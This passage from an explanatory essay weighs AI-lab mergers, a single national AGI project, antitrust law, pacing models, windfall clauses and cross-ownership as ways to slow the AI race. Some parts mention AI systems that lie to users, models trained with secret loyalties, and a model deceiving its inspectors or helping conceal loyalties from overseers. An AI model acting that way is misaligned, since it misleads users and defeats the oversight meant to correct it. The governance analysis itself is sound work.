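The debate also covered who should take over whom. One contributor thought a forced takeover of Anthropic by OpenAI would not help, because other competitors would remain and he trusted OpenAI's leaders less. He thought a takeover of both by Google's parent, Alphabet, would help, because it would remove much of the race pressure and Alphabet had better security and less commercial need for rapid advances. Another contributor objected to judging each removal on its own, since with one lab gone, fewer others would have to drop out before the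 race ended. The reply was that one large company may be harder to dislodge than two companies half its size.

The Colossus leases have since produced part of what opponents of a takeover feared. Much of xAI's computing power has gone to Anthropic and Google, yet xAI's successor is still developing Grok. The leases could also be a step towards leaving the race. Platformer's *Did xAI just concede the AI race?* argues that Musk would not have made the deal with Anthropic if he had been ahead, and thezvi, in *AI #196*, thinks SpaceX should probably give up and rent out its chips. A commenter on *ai 167 the prior restraint era begins* found it hard to believe that Musk had lost interest in frontier models, and suggested instead that SpaceX kept the newer chips in Colossus 2 because they are more profitable. SpaceX later decided to rent out part of Colossus 2 as well, which makes this explanation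 less convincing.

### How American merger law treats these deals

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger law, prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. A merger of two leading labs would be an obvious target. Under their 2023 guidelines, the American competition agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. They presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the total by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. If five labs each had 20% of the market, a merger of two would raise the total from 2,000 to 2,800.

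The measure rises by twice the product of the merging companies' shares, so mergers between the largest competitors face the strongest legal objections. Suppose labs A, B and C have 50%, 35% and 15% of the market. A merger of A and B adds 3,500 points, and a merger of B and C adds 1,050. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, though, risk falls most when the leader absorbs its closest rival, and a merger of the two followers can increase it. If market shares reflect capability, the merger that would reduce risk most is also the hardest to get approved.

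Hiring deals are harder to classify because the start-up remains a separate company. The National Law Review summarises David Wong's argument that researchers are assets, so hiring a start-up's core team can count as acquiring assets under Section 7. Kazimirov suggests that the deal could be treated as a sale of the start-up's main assets or as a merger in all but name. Courts have not settled the question. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition agencies, has announced an investigation. A senior official at the other, the Justice Department, has called hiring deals a possible "red flag" when they seem designed to avoid review.

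Even if a hiring deal counts as an acquisition, the government would have to define the market and show that the deal would probably harm competition. Kazimirov thinks this is very difficult to do for one small start-up at a time, so he recommends examining similar deals together. He considers Google's deal with Character.AI the most likely of the 2024 deals to be anticompetitive and Amazon's with Adept the least likely. A court also cannot reasonably order researchers back to their old employer. He instead proposes requiring companies that absorb start-ups this way to give up some control over their larger partners, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

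A lab in financial trouble might use the failing-firm defence, which allows an otherwise illegal merger if the lab would have disappeared anyway. The lab has to show that it can't pay its debts in the near future, can't recover through bankruptcy, and has looked for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. SpaceXAI could hardly meet the first condition, since its parent was worth about $1.9 trillion in November 2026. The last condition also favours a buyer from outside the race that would keep the lab competing over a leading lab that might close it.

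A safety benefit would probably not justify a merger that fails these tests. In a 1963 case about two Philadelphia banks, the Supreme Court ruled that social or economic benefits cannot justify a merger that substantially lessens competition. Companies can argue that a merger makes them more efficient, but they have to show that the gains are verifiable, depend on the merger and prevent the loss of competition. Two labs could try to show that pooling their safety researchers would give customers a more reliable product, but they shouldn't expect to win by arguing that less competition would slow AI down, since competition authorities count that as a harm.

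The agencies could choose not to sue, but state attorneys general and injured competitors can bring their own cases. A law would be more secure. Three years after the Philadelphia ruling, Congress let regulators approve a bank merger if its benefits to the community clearly outweigh the harm to competition. Congress could give AI regulators a similar power to weigh safety, though they would then have to judge whether a merged lab would be more careful.

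## A single national project, foreign rivals and concentrated power

Competition law would make it hard for leading labs to merge on their own, but a government could combine every frontier lab in the country or close all but the leading one. Either would end the domestic race. The race with other countries would continue, and one group of leaders would control the country's most capable AI.

The idea has some official support in the United States. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act, which is also the legal basis for the planned transfer of chips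 in *AI 2027*.

### The case for one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single national project in 2024. In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks the labs will "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and that the government would deal with the venture much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, but he does not expect the army to employ them.

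Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors until they reach superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person. In Situational Awareness' *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a lead matters for safety because the leading country may need to stop for perhaps six months during the explosion to make sure it can still control its systems. A two-year lead would allow that, while a two-month lead would leave no margin.

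A country with several competing labs could waste even a long lead over its rivals. Suppose the best American lab is six months ahead of China but only one month ahead of the next American lab. If it pauses for more than a month, the second lab overtakes it. A single national project could pause for up to six months before China caught up. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could achieve the same result, because he expects the situation to change every week and the evidence to be ambiguous.

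He also thinks that no private company could protect its models from Chinese spies without the government's help, and that company executives should not command what may be the most powerful weapon ever built.

A commenter on *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project*, an online discussion, gives a reason for having fewer projects even if none is racing. Each attempt to build AGI might produce a system that no one can control. If that risk is 5% per project and the projects are independent, the chance that at least one produces such a system is 14% with three projects and 26% with six.

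### Whether one project is inevitable

Aschenbrenner presents the project mainly as a prediction. He argues that if it is coming anyway, the government should start early, while there is time to improve security and build a working merged lab.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, disputes the prediction that AI development will consolidate into a single project. It accepts that rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. For example, if AGI costs 100 to build and brings in 250, two projects that split the revenue equally would each earn 125 and cover their costs, while three would each earn about 83 and lose money. The government could also get closely involved through contracts and partnerships without merging the labs. *Soft Nationalization* likewise predicts that the government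 will gradually increase its control over separate labs. It considers full consolidation legally, politically and practically unlikely in an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding.

Commentators still disagreed about government control of AI in 2026. In June, Adam Thierer opposed government control or ownership of AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. In October, Ackerman called for a government takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into public national laboratories if they fail financially. That would change their ownership, but it would reduce the number of labs only if the government also combined them.

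### When a longer lead allows a pause

Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether centralising Western AGI development would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. By "Western" they mostly mean American, since they expect no plausible developers outside the US and China.

They agree that one project would reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could limit racing even if the labs stayed separate. Competition can also reward safety, for example when labs examine each other's systems or publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

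A single national project could help or hurt the US in its race with China. Pooling chips should speed up American development and lengthen the US lead, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow development down. China might also respond by centralising its own development, possibly more efficiently than the US.

The next table illustrates these possibilities with invented numbers. It assumes that the leading American lab would reach AGI in 12 months, the next American lab in 13 and China in 18. The longest pause is how long the leader can stop after reaching AGI before the nearest rival catches up.

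| | United States reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate American labs | 12 months | 18 months | 1 month |
| Separate labs, with a rule that makes all of them pause together | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| One project, 1.5 times as fast | 8 months | 18 months | 10 months |
| One project, and both countries become 1.5 times as fast | 8 months | 12 months | 4 months |
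| One project, but only China becomes 1.5 times as fast | 12 months | 12 months | None |
| One project, 1.5 times as fast, but China steals the finished model | 8 months | 8 months | None |

If both countries speed up equally, the American lead shrinks from six months to four, because China makes the same progress in less time. The single project can still pause for longer than the leading separate lab could, so a merger can make a slowdown possible even though it shortens the national lead.

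A rule for separate labs would allow a longer pause than that merger, but only if the government could enforce it. Hadshar and Davidson think it could, though they list this among the ways their best guess might be wrong. One of their critics argues that rules strict enough to work would amount to centralisation, since a central body would decide who could train which models. Hadshar and Davidson use the term only when a single project does all the pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Separate labs would still have several owners, so no single group would have sole control of the technology.

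Speeding up does not give the United States more time overall. If it uses its whole lead, it has to move on when China catches up, however early it reached AGI. In the third row, the total is still 18 months, but researchers have an AGI to study for ten of those months instead of six. This is an improvement if, as Hadshar and Davidson believe, the most valuable time for safety work is between human-level AI and superintelligence. If China speeds up too, the total falls to 12 months.

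The project also has to know how long its lead is. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. If the project estimated its lead at four months but could be wrong by three, it could safely pause for only one month. Its leaders would also have to be willing to pause. A government that had merged the labs to beat China might find a pause hard to defend, even with a long lead.

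Hostility between countries could cancel much of the benefit as well. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety is limited by the rival with the smallest ratio of lead to enmity, which is not always the closest one. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of a domestic lab with an enmity of 0.4, and 0.5 ahead of a foreign lab with an enmity of 1. Both ratios are 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Absorbing the domestic lab leaves it at 50%, and if the foreign lab then closes the gap to 0.4, the risk rises to 60%. (This example extends the model to rivals with different levels of enmity.)

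### How a foreign rival might respond

A rival government could do more than speed up its research in response to a merger. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that China might try harder to steal American models, or try to slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's chips.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a foreign rival might even attack a national project. They start from the assumption that makes such a project seem urgent, that the first country with superintelligence could defeat any other, including one with nuclear weapons. If other governments believe this, they will see the project as a threat to their survival. They might consider a limited cyber or conventional attack on its data centres or chip factories less dangerous than letting it finish.

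According to Katzke and Futerman, a country can avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, if it keeps the project secret, or if its rivals think they can still win. Rivals that didn't understand would have no reason to race, and the project would probably be too large to hide. The remaining possibility is a close race, which a merger is supposed to end. By this reasoning, a long lead would let a country pause without being overtaken, but it would also give rivals more reason to attack, and the pause would give them more time to do so.

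The argument is weaker if superintelligence would not be so decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. But they warn that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice countries face as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that both hold back and races only because it expects the other to race. In the earlier payoff table, by contrast, each lab gains by rushing, no matter what its rival does.

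Suppose that China values the outcome at 10 if both countries hold back, 8 if it races alone, 4 if both race and 0 if only the United States does. If it thinks the United States is 75% likely to hold back, holding back is worth 7.5 and racing is worth 7. If an American merger lowers that estimate to 50%, holding back is worth 5 and racing is worth 6. The merger would then start a race that neither country wanted. (The numbers are invented.)

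This matters more if China has not yet committed to racing. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear bent on superintelligence, but Aschenbrenner expects it to make an all-out effort once AI's economic and military importance becomes obvious, whatever the United States does. He thinks China could compete by building power plants and data centres faster and by stealing American algorithms. If he is right, China would soon learn most of what a merger would reveal anyway.

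A critic of Hadshar and Davidson similarly argues that, at any given level of capability, a model should be equally worth stealing whoever built it. One of the two replies that the merger itself would show China that the American government considered AGI decisive and intended to dominate. The critic adds that a merger for the sake of safety might look less threatening than one meant to beat China. That seems right, but other governments would have to believe the stated reason, and the 2024 recommendation was explicitly about racing.

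The United States could also lengthen its lead without a merger. Anthropic argues that democracies are already ahead and mostly need to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. But a longer national lead would not stop American labs from racing each other, so none of them could safely use most of it.

### Security

A single project should be easier to secure in some ways, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, a larger budget and access to government protection. Hadshar and Davidson expect that its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be harder to steal. But they also expect spies to try harder, and perhaps to start before the defences are ready.

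In the online discussion, a supporter of centralisation gives a numerical example. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If there are three labs instead, the attacker must divide its efforts and has only a 33% chance against each, but its chance of succeeding at least once is 70%. The calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent and that the labs have equally capable models, so that stealing from any one of them would do as much harm as stealing from the single project.

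On the same assumptions, three labs would be as secure as the single project if the government could reduce the risk at each to about 21%. One of the paper's defenders thinks the government could give two to five projects very strong protection, and that security only has to be good enough, not the best possible.

A single project could also have more weak points if it were much larger. The same defender imagines the government replacing three labs of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000. There would be one organisation to protect instead of three, but more than three times as many people could leak secrets.

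*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and warns that a national project would be difficult to secure. If the claim is true, merging the labs without new vetting could give spies in one lab access to the work of all the others. Aschenbrenner proposes extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave, but those measures might drive away some of the people the merger was meant to bring together.

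Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation would do more to stop weaker groups from stealing model weights than to stop China. Terrorists or small states might give up if the weights became harder to steal, but China has more skilled spies and would have a stronger motive. A single project might therefore limit the spread of dangerous AI without protecting the American lead.

### One leadership and fewer safety methods

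Separate labs can try different ways of making AI safe, and one lab's success may help the others. In the discussion, a defender of multiple projects suggests that one responsible lab could find a method that works, or show convincingly that the usual training methods are dangerous. The commenter who compared each project to another risky attempt doubts that companies would share valuable discoveries, and thinks it is easier for a dangerous AI to do harm than for a safe one to prevent it.

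Suppose each project has a 40% chance of making its AI safe. With five independent projects, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, but only a 1% chance that all five do. Five projects are therefore much better than one if a single success protects everyone, and much worse if a single failure is fatal. Real labs use similar methods and hire from the same group of researchers, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the number of projects matters less than this example suggests.

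The defender thinks that one good lab matters more now, but that one bad lab could matter more once AI can design weapons capable of ending civilisation. If so, the best time to merge would be shortly before that point, which would be hard to identify. In a later reply, a participant on the same side wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six. By then, several companies had released models that blatantly lied to users, and many customers had used them anyway, which weakened the hope that competition would reward safety.

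A single project could fund several safety teams, but the same leaders would decide which methods to pursue and whether the results were good enough. If the leaders were wrong, no other lab could show it. Some commenters worried about whom the president would appoint. A careless appointment would be a problem at one of five labs, but it could determine the outcome if there were only a single national project.

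The commenters also argued about whether research on nuclear fusion shows the danger of backing one approach. One claimed that supporters of large reactors called tokamaks won most of the government funding for about half a century, leaving little for designs that might have worked better. Others replied that fusion lacked the magnets, materials and electronics it needed, so researchers may have concentrated on one approach because the problem was hard. The Manhattan Project is an even weaker comparison, because hardly any Western work on the bomb existed for it to merge.

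One of the paper's defenders does not see slower research as an advantage of centralisation, even if it does occur. The defender argues that bureaucracy slows everything and makes people less competent, when the aim should be to slow the dangerous parts and do the safety work well. Still, a single project could pause to investigate a warning sign without first having to persuade domestic competitors to wait.

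### Who would control the project

Hadshar and Davidson give three reasons why a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any separate lab and no domestic competitors to expose misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have worse AI. It would work more closely with the government, which would make both less independent.

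These conditions could help a small group seize power. The group could keep the most advanced systems for itself and train them to have secret loyalties, or hidden tendencies to favour the people who built them. If there were several labs, outside experts would have a better chance of noticing this. But competition could also make such abuse easier, because executives in a hurry have an excuse to skip internal checks.

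Aschenbrenner fears private companies more than the American government. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and notes that special arrangements for governing AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them. By contrast, courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the government.

But those restraints depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. In his discussion of dictatorship, Aschenbrenner himself warns that a leader could program robotic soldiers and police to obey perfectly. An American president with such a force could carry out illegal orders without the cooperation of generals. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even a project that kept control of its AI would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to defend.

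Keeping the labs separate would not necessarily prevent concentrated power. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an extreme scenario in which a few AI companies absorb much of the economy and become part of the national security system. They could then punish a company or a country by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho recommends competition policy as one remedy. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government after a large enough intelligence explosion. A merger adds less to the danger if one lab would get that far ahead anyway.

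How much weight to give the risk of concentrated power depends partly on how likely people are to lose control of AI. In a hypothetical example, a single project cuts the chance of losing control by a fifth but makes a permanent dictatorship five percentage points more likely. The project lowers the chance of losing control by only two points if that chance starts at 10%, but by ten points if it starts at 50%. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many others do, and acknowledge that a higher estimate could change their conclusion. One of their critics would rather have almost any group of people in charge than lose control to AI. A defender replied that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

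### What public oversight would need

One project might be easier to supervise than several. Inspectors would have one organisation to understand, Congress could control its budget, and fewer people would have to agree to stop it.

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, since neither Congress nor the vice president knew about it. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the leaders of an AGI project. This would help at the beginning, but senators could not tell from a confirmation hearing whether the project later trained a model to deceive its inspectors. Secrecy would also limit public debate, because the project would have to hide much of its work from foreign spies.

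The overseers would therefore need access to secret work, enough technical knowledge to understand it and the power to stop a training run. The project's leaders should not be able to dismiss them or control their budget. The overseers would also need AI tools from outside the project, since a model with secret loyalties might help conceal those loyalties.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest several measures that could keep outsiders able to check the work. They propose restricting political lobbying and investment in the media, and letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. To stop any leading project from getting too far ahead, they suggest requiring it to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

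A commenter proposes a more limited "Pre-Training Project", which would do only pre-training, safety assessment and whatever else those tasks required. More than five companies would turn its models into products. This would end the domestic race to train larger models and keep the project out of politics and commerce. But the project would still build AI agents for its own research and could have them before anyone else. If those agents enabled rapid progress, the project could gain a decisive advantage without selling anything.

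A government can also remove oversight more easily than competition. A company that stops selling good products loses customers to its competitors, whereas a single project that stops sharing its models only breaks a rule, and the officials who enforce it may depend on the project. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a convincing plan for stopping a very powerful project from ignoring its overseers. Setting up the oversight before the merger would at least let the overseers establish themselves while they still had some power over the project.

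### Projects with several countries

A multinational project could pose less of a threat to other countries than a national one, depending on who joined. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies. His model is the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it without each other's consent. The partners could restrain each other and would control more of the chip supply. Other countries would receive peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. But China would still be outside and might see the coalition as a larger version of the same threat.

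Other proposals would include foreign rivals. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2023 plan by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis for a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would develop advanced AI while its members banned such work elsewhere. In the discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's paper, one participant thought the argument for combining American and Chinese projects was probably stronger than the one for combining only American projects. The American government can regulate American labs, but no government can regulate labs in both countries.

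Such a project would be hard to set up and secure. One of the paper's defenders thought it very unlikely that the United States and China would agree to work together. Another participant expected each country to pass on what it learned to a secret project at home. The race would then continue out of sight, and both sides would benefit from the shared research.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is more optimistic, and tentatively considers such a project feasible and desirable. An interview about the same series of papers, published by Forethought, discusses Intelsat, an international satellite communications organisation, as a possible model. Under this model, countries would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon, and membership and voting rules would be designed to make a US-led coalition workable. Sharing the benefits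 with other countries might make the project less threatening, but leaving the United States in charge would limit how much their votes protected them.

Sharing control between countries could make it harder for one government to seize the project, since the others would be watching. But if the project included every capable country, no outside developer would be left to expose its mistakes. A commenter prefers computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a coalition to develop several AGIs at the same time on separate computing clusters. That would preserve some independent checks, as long as the members could not secretly take over each other's systems.

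## Agreements and shared profits in place of a merger

Labs that stay separate can also slow down together, either because each expects the others to hold back or because an agreement leaves them less to gain by winning the race. This would avoid putting one group of leaders in charge of everything. In Gan's model, a common rule that delays three labs by at most a year reduces the risk slightly more than removing one of them does. But each lab may gain by breaking such a rule, and American competition law may prohibit the labs from making one.

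### When two firms hold back without a merger

Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a merger or a government order. In their model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed, g, that is slower than racing. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, but it is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. Pacing means advancing together at the threshold's speed, which keeps the risk at zero.

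A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances at full speed and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. If both firms slow down from racing to pacing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A leader that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ per year, and these two costs decide what happens:

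- Pacing is stable if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).
- Constant racing is stable if λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

Suppose α is 60% a year, β is 40%, the threshold rises at half of full speed, and firms discount future profits by 25% a year. These numbers are invented. Slowing down together then lowers each firm's annual growth by 10 percentage points, while slowing down alone lowers a firm's growth by 30. The values below are multiples of a firm's current annual profit.

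| Annual risk above the threshold | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 10.0 | Racing |
| 20% | 6.7 | 4.0 | Pacing or racing |
| 35% | 6.7 | 2.5 | Pacing |

At a risk of 5%, both firms prefer racing, so a single owner that kept the two projects level would race too. A merger would help most at 20%, where both firms prefer pacing but may race because each expects the other to. Anything that made restraint believable could help just as much. (The comparison with a single owner is not in the paper.)

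In this middle range, the leader may keep racing even when it has little to lose by slowing down. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing, but that difference is enough to make it race.

### What the leader and the follower do

When pacing works, the follower races until it catches up with the leader. The leader may first go a little further above the threshold, then pause until its rival or the threshold catches up. Once the two are level, both wait for the threshold and advance with it. The leader gives up its lead so that its rival will slow down too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a leader can be careful only because it is ahead.

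This arrangement works partly because the follower is in a hurry. If the follower slowed down early, the leader would have to wait longer for it to catch up and would be less willing to wait at all. A rule that made both firms slow down immediately would avoid this problem, but it would preserve the leader's advantage, so the follower might not accept it.

Pausing does not remove the danger from systems already above the threshold. In the example with a 20% risk, two evenly matched firms pause only if they are less than about one year of full-speed progress above the threshold, which means a wait of up to two years. If they are further above it, they keep racing, because they would lose too much growth during the long wait while the danger continued. A single owner of both projects would make the same choice, so neither a merger nor an agreement would help if it came too late.

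Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the threshold rose at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the two cutoffs would fall from 10% and 30% to 4% and 12%, and constant racing would no longer be stable at a risk of 20%. But if the risk starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms advance. Patient firms are more willing to pace in that case, because they give more weight to the high risks that come late in a race.

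### Hidden capabilities

A firm that can hide its progress can race while its rival is still pacing itself. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm sees its rival's advances only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys them. If the lag is six months and the threshold rises at half speed, a cheating firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. Its rival can start racing once it finds out, but it cannot undo the lead.

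The next table applies the paper's formula to the invented numbers above:

| Annual risk above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Pacing is never stable |
| 11% | 4 months |
| 12% | 8 months |
| 15% | 20 months |
| 20% | 44 months |
| 30% or more | Any lag |

So a delay of a few months matters only when the danger is barely high enough to support restraint. Labs can shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR, one of the groups OpenAI has agreed to let inside. But an evaluator that checks a lab's safeguards shortens the delay only if it also tells rivals how capable the lab's unreleased models are.

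The model assumes that both firms know where the threshold is and how dangerous crossing it would be. Real labs disagree about this. In the example, a lab that put the risk at 5% would race even if its rival put it at 20% and was willing to pace. There are also more than two frontier labs, and the paper does not show whether restraint survives with three or more. On the other hand, the firms in the model ignore harm to everyone else, and labs that cared about that harm would be more willing to slow down.

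### Pledging the winnings

Labs would also have less reason to race if winning were worth less to them. A windfall clause is a promise by every lab to donate a large share of any extraordinary profits from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. Bova and colleagues added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model and found that it can make the race safer by narrowing the gap between winning and losing.

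Let t be the share of the prize that the winner donates, and let d measure how bad the labs consider a donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause then changes the enmity between labs, e, to:

effective enmity = e(1 − t)/(1 − td)

The leader's safety is its lead divided by this number, up to a maximum of 1. In the earlier three-lab example, the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1. If d is 0.3, the formula gives:

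| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Leader expects | Follower expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 66% | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 24% | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| About 85% | 0.20 | 0% | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The leader gains more from the lower risk than it loses by donating. It does best with the smallest pledge that makes the race completely safe, which is about 85% in this example. A pledge of 78% would reduce the risk to 30%, the same level as if lab A had absorbed lab B.

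The labs can make this promise before or after they learn who is ahead. If they don't yet know, two labs with μ = 2 and e = 0.5 would each gain by pledging everything if d is at most about 0.4. Labs are more willing to pledge when the race is more dangerous, and with three labs and an enmity of 1, the limit rises to 0.84. Once the labs know their positions, a leader whose safety would otherwise be s can still gain from some clause if d is at most 1/(1 + s), or 0.83 in the example. Bova and colleagues conclude that labs would seldom want to leave a clause they had already joined. But a leader that had pledged 100% would want to renegotiate, and a leader far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway would only lose money by joining.

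In the model, the clause takes effect only if every lab signs. This ensures that no lab gives up profits while a rival keeps its own, but it lets any single lab block the agreement. The winner might also break its promise to share profits, since a company with transformative AI could have the power to disrupt any lawsuit against it.

Money may not be the main reason for enmity either. If a lab fears what its rival would do with AGI, a donation would not reduce the rival's control over it. Investors would also have to give up most of the return they hoped for, and OpenAI's removal of its cap on shareholders' returns in 2025 suggests they would resist.

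### Stakes in a rival

Labs can share profits without a pledge if the owner of one lab holds shares in another. Amazon and Google have made multi-billion-dollar investments in Anthropic, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic asks court to ‘prune’ Universal lawsuit*. Google also owns a direct competitor, Google DeepMind, so it would lose part of its investment if its own lab drove Anthropic out of the market.

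The effect depends on who makes the decisions. The table shows how different kinds of ownership would change spending on speed in the earlier contest between two labs for a prize of 100:

| Ownership | Lab G spends | Lab A spends |
|---|---|---|
| No shared ownership | 25 | 25 |
| G's owner holds 20% of A but has no say in its decisions | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| Each lab's managers count 20% of the other lab's profit as their own | 20 | 20 |
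| An outside investor holds 20% of both but has no say in either | 25 | 25 |
| One owner controls both | As little as possible | As little as possible |

A passive stake in a rival lab restrains the buyer's own lab, because the buyer shares in the rival's gains. It hardly affects the rival, whose managers still gain by beating the buyer's lab. An outside investor with passive stakes in both labs may prefer them to slow down, but it cannot change their behavior without board seats, votes or some other influence. American merger law exempts shares that a company buys purely as an investment and does not use to reduce competition, so the stakes that are legally easiest to hold are also the least likely to reduce rivalry.

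An investor with shares in every lab also has more to lose in a disaster. In Gan's terms, it would take into account the hazard that each lab imposes on the others. But some investors profit from the race. Nvidia has invested in several AI developers and sells them chips, so it might lose more from a slowdown in chip sales than it gained from less intense competition.

A large investment also lets a lab buy chips and hire researchers it could not otherwise afford. Suppose Google's own lab and Anthropic initially spent the same amount on speed. If Google's stake in Anthropic led Google's lab to spend a fifth less but allowed Anthropic to spend a third more, the two together would spend more than before. Minority stakes could therefore add a strong competitor to the race instead of reducing rivalry between existing ones.

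### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American competition law, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without looking at their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm to competition.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways labs could cooperate. They could test each other's models, report accidents, share safety methods, pool computing power for safety work, set standards or agree to pause when a model proves dangerous. Most of these leave the labs free to compete. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause is harder to defend because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict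 output.

OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause also raises an antitrust problem. If OpenAI stopped competing without helping a rival, it would be acting alone, and there would be no agreement to challenge. But a rival would probably have to consent to OpenAI's help, and a court might treat that arrangement as an illegal restriction of output.

Existing antitrust exceptions do not clearly cover a pause. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats, which helps with safety work, but it does not let them slow down together.

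The competition agencies could also give guidance without waiting for Congress. They could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department states how it views a planned agreement.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of competition experts whether labs that slow down together need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned that the Supreme Court's *Professional Engineers* decision may not allow judges to weigh safety against a loss of competition. In that 1978 case, a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public, and the Court rejected the argument.

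Section 1 would not restrict a merged lab in this way, since a single company can decide how fast to develop its own products. Two labs that are legally barred from agreeing to pause could therefore pause after merging, but the merger would first have to pass the much stricter tests that apply to leading competitors.

### The call for a slowdown and the lawsuit

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to Yildirim, it would exempt AI labs from parts of competition law to make safety cooperation easier. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that he wanted the government to mediate between the labs or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

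Altman wrote that OpenAI could start work without an exemption or new legislation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared this to airlines, which may share sensitive information about safety. The comparison works well for sharing accident reports and test results, but not for an agreed limit on AI development, which would be more like airlines agreeing to limit how many flights they offer.

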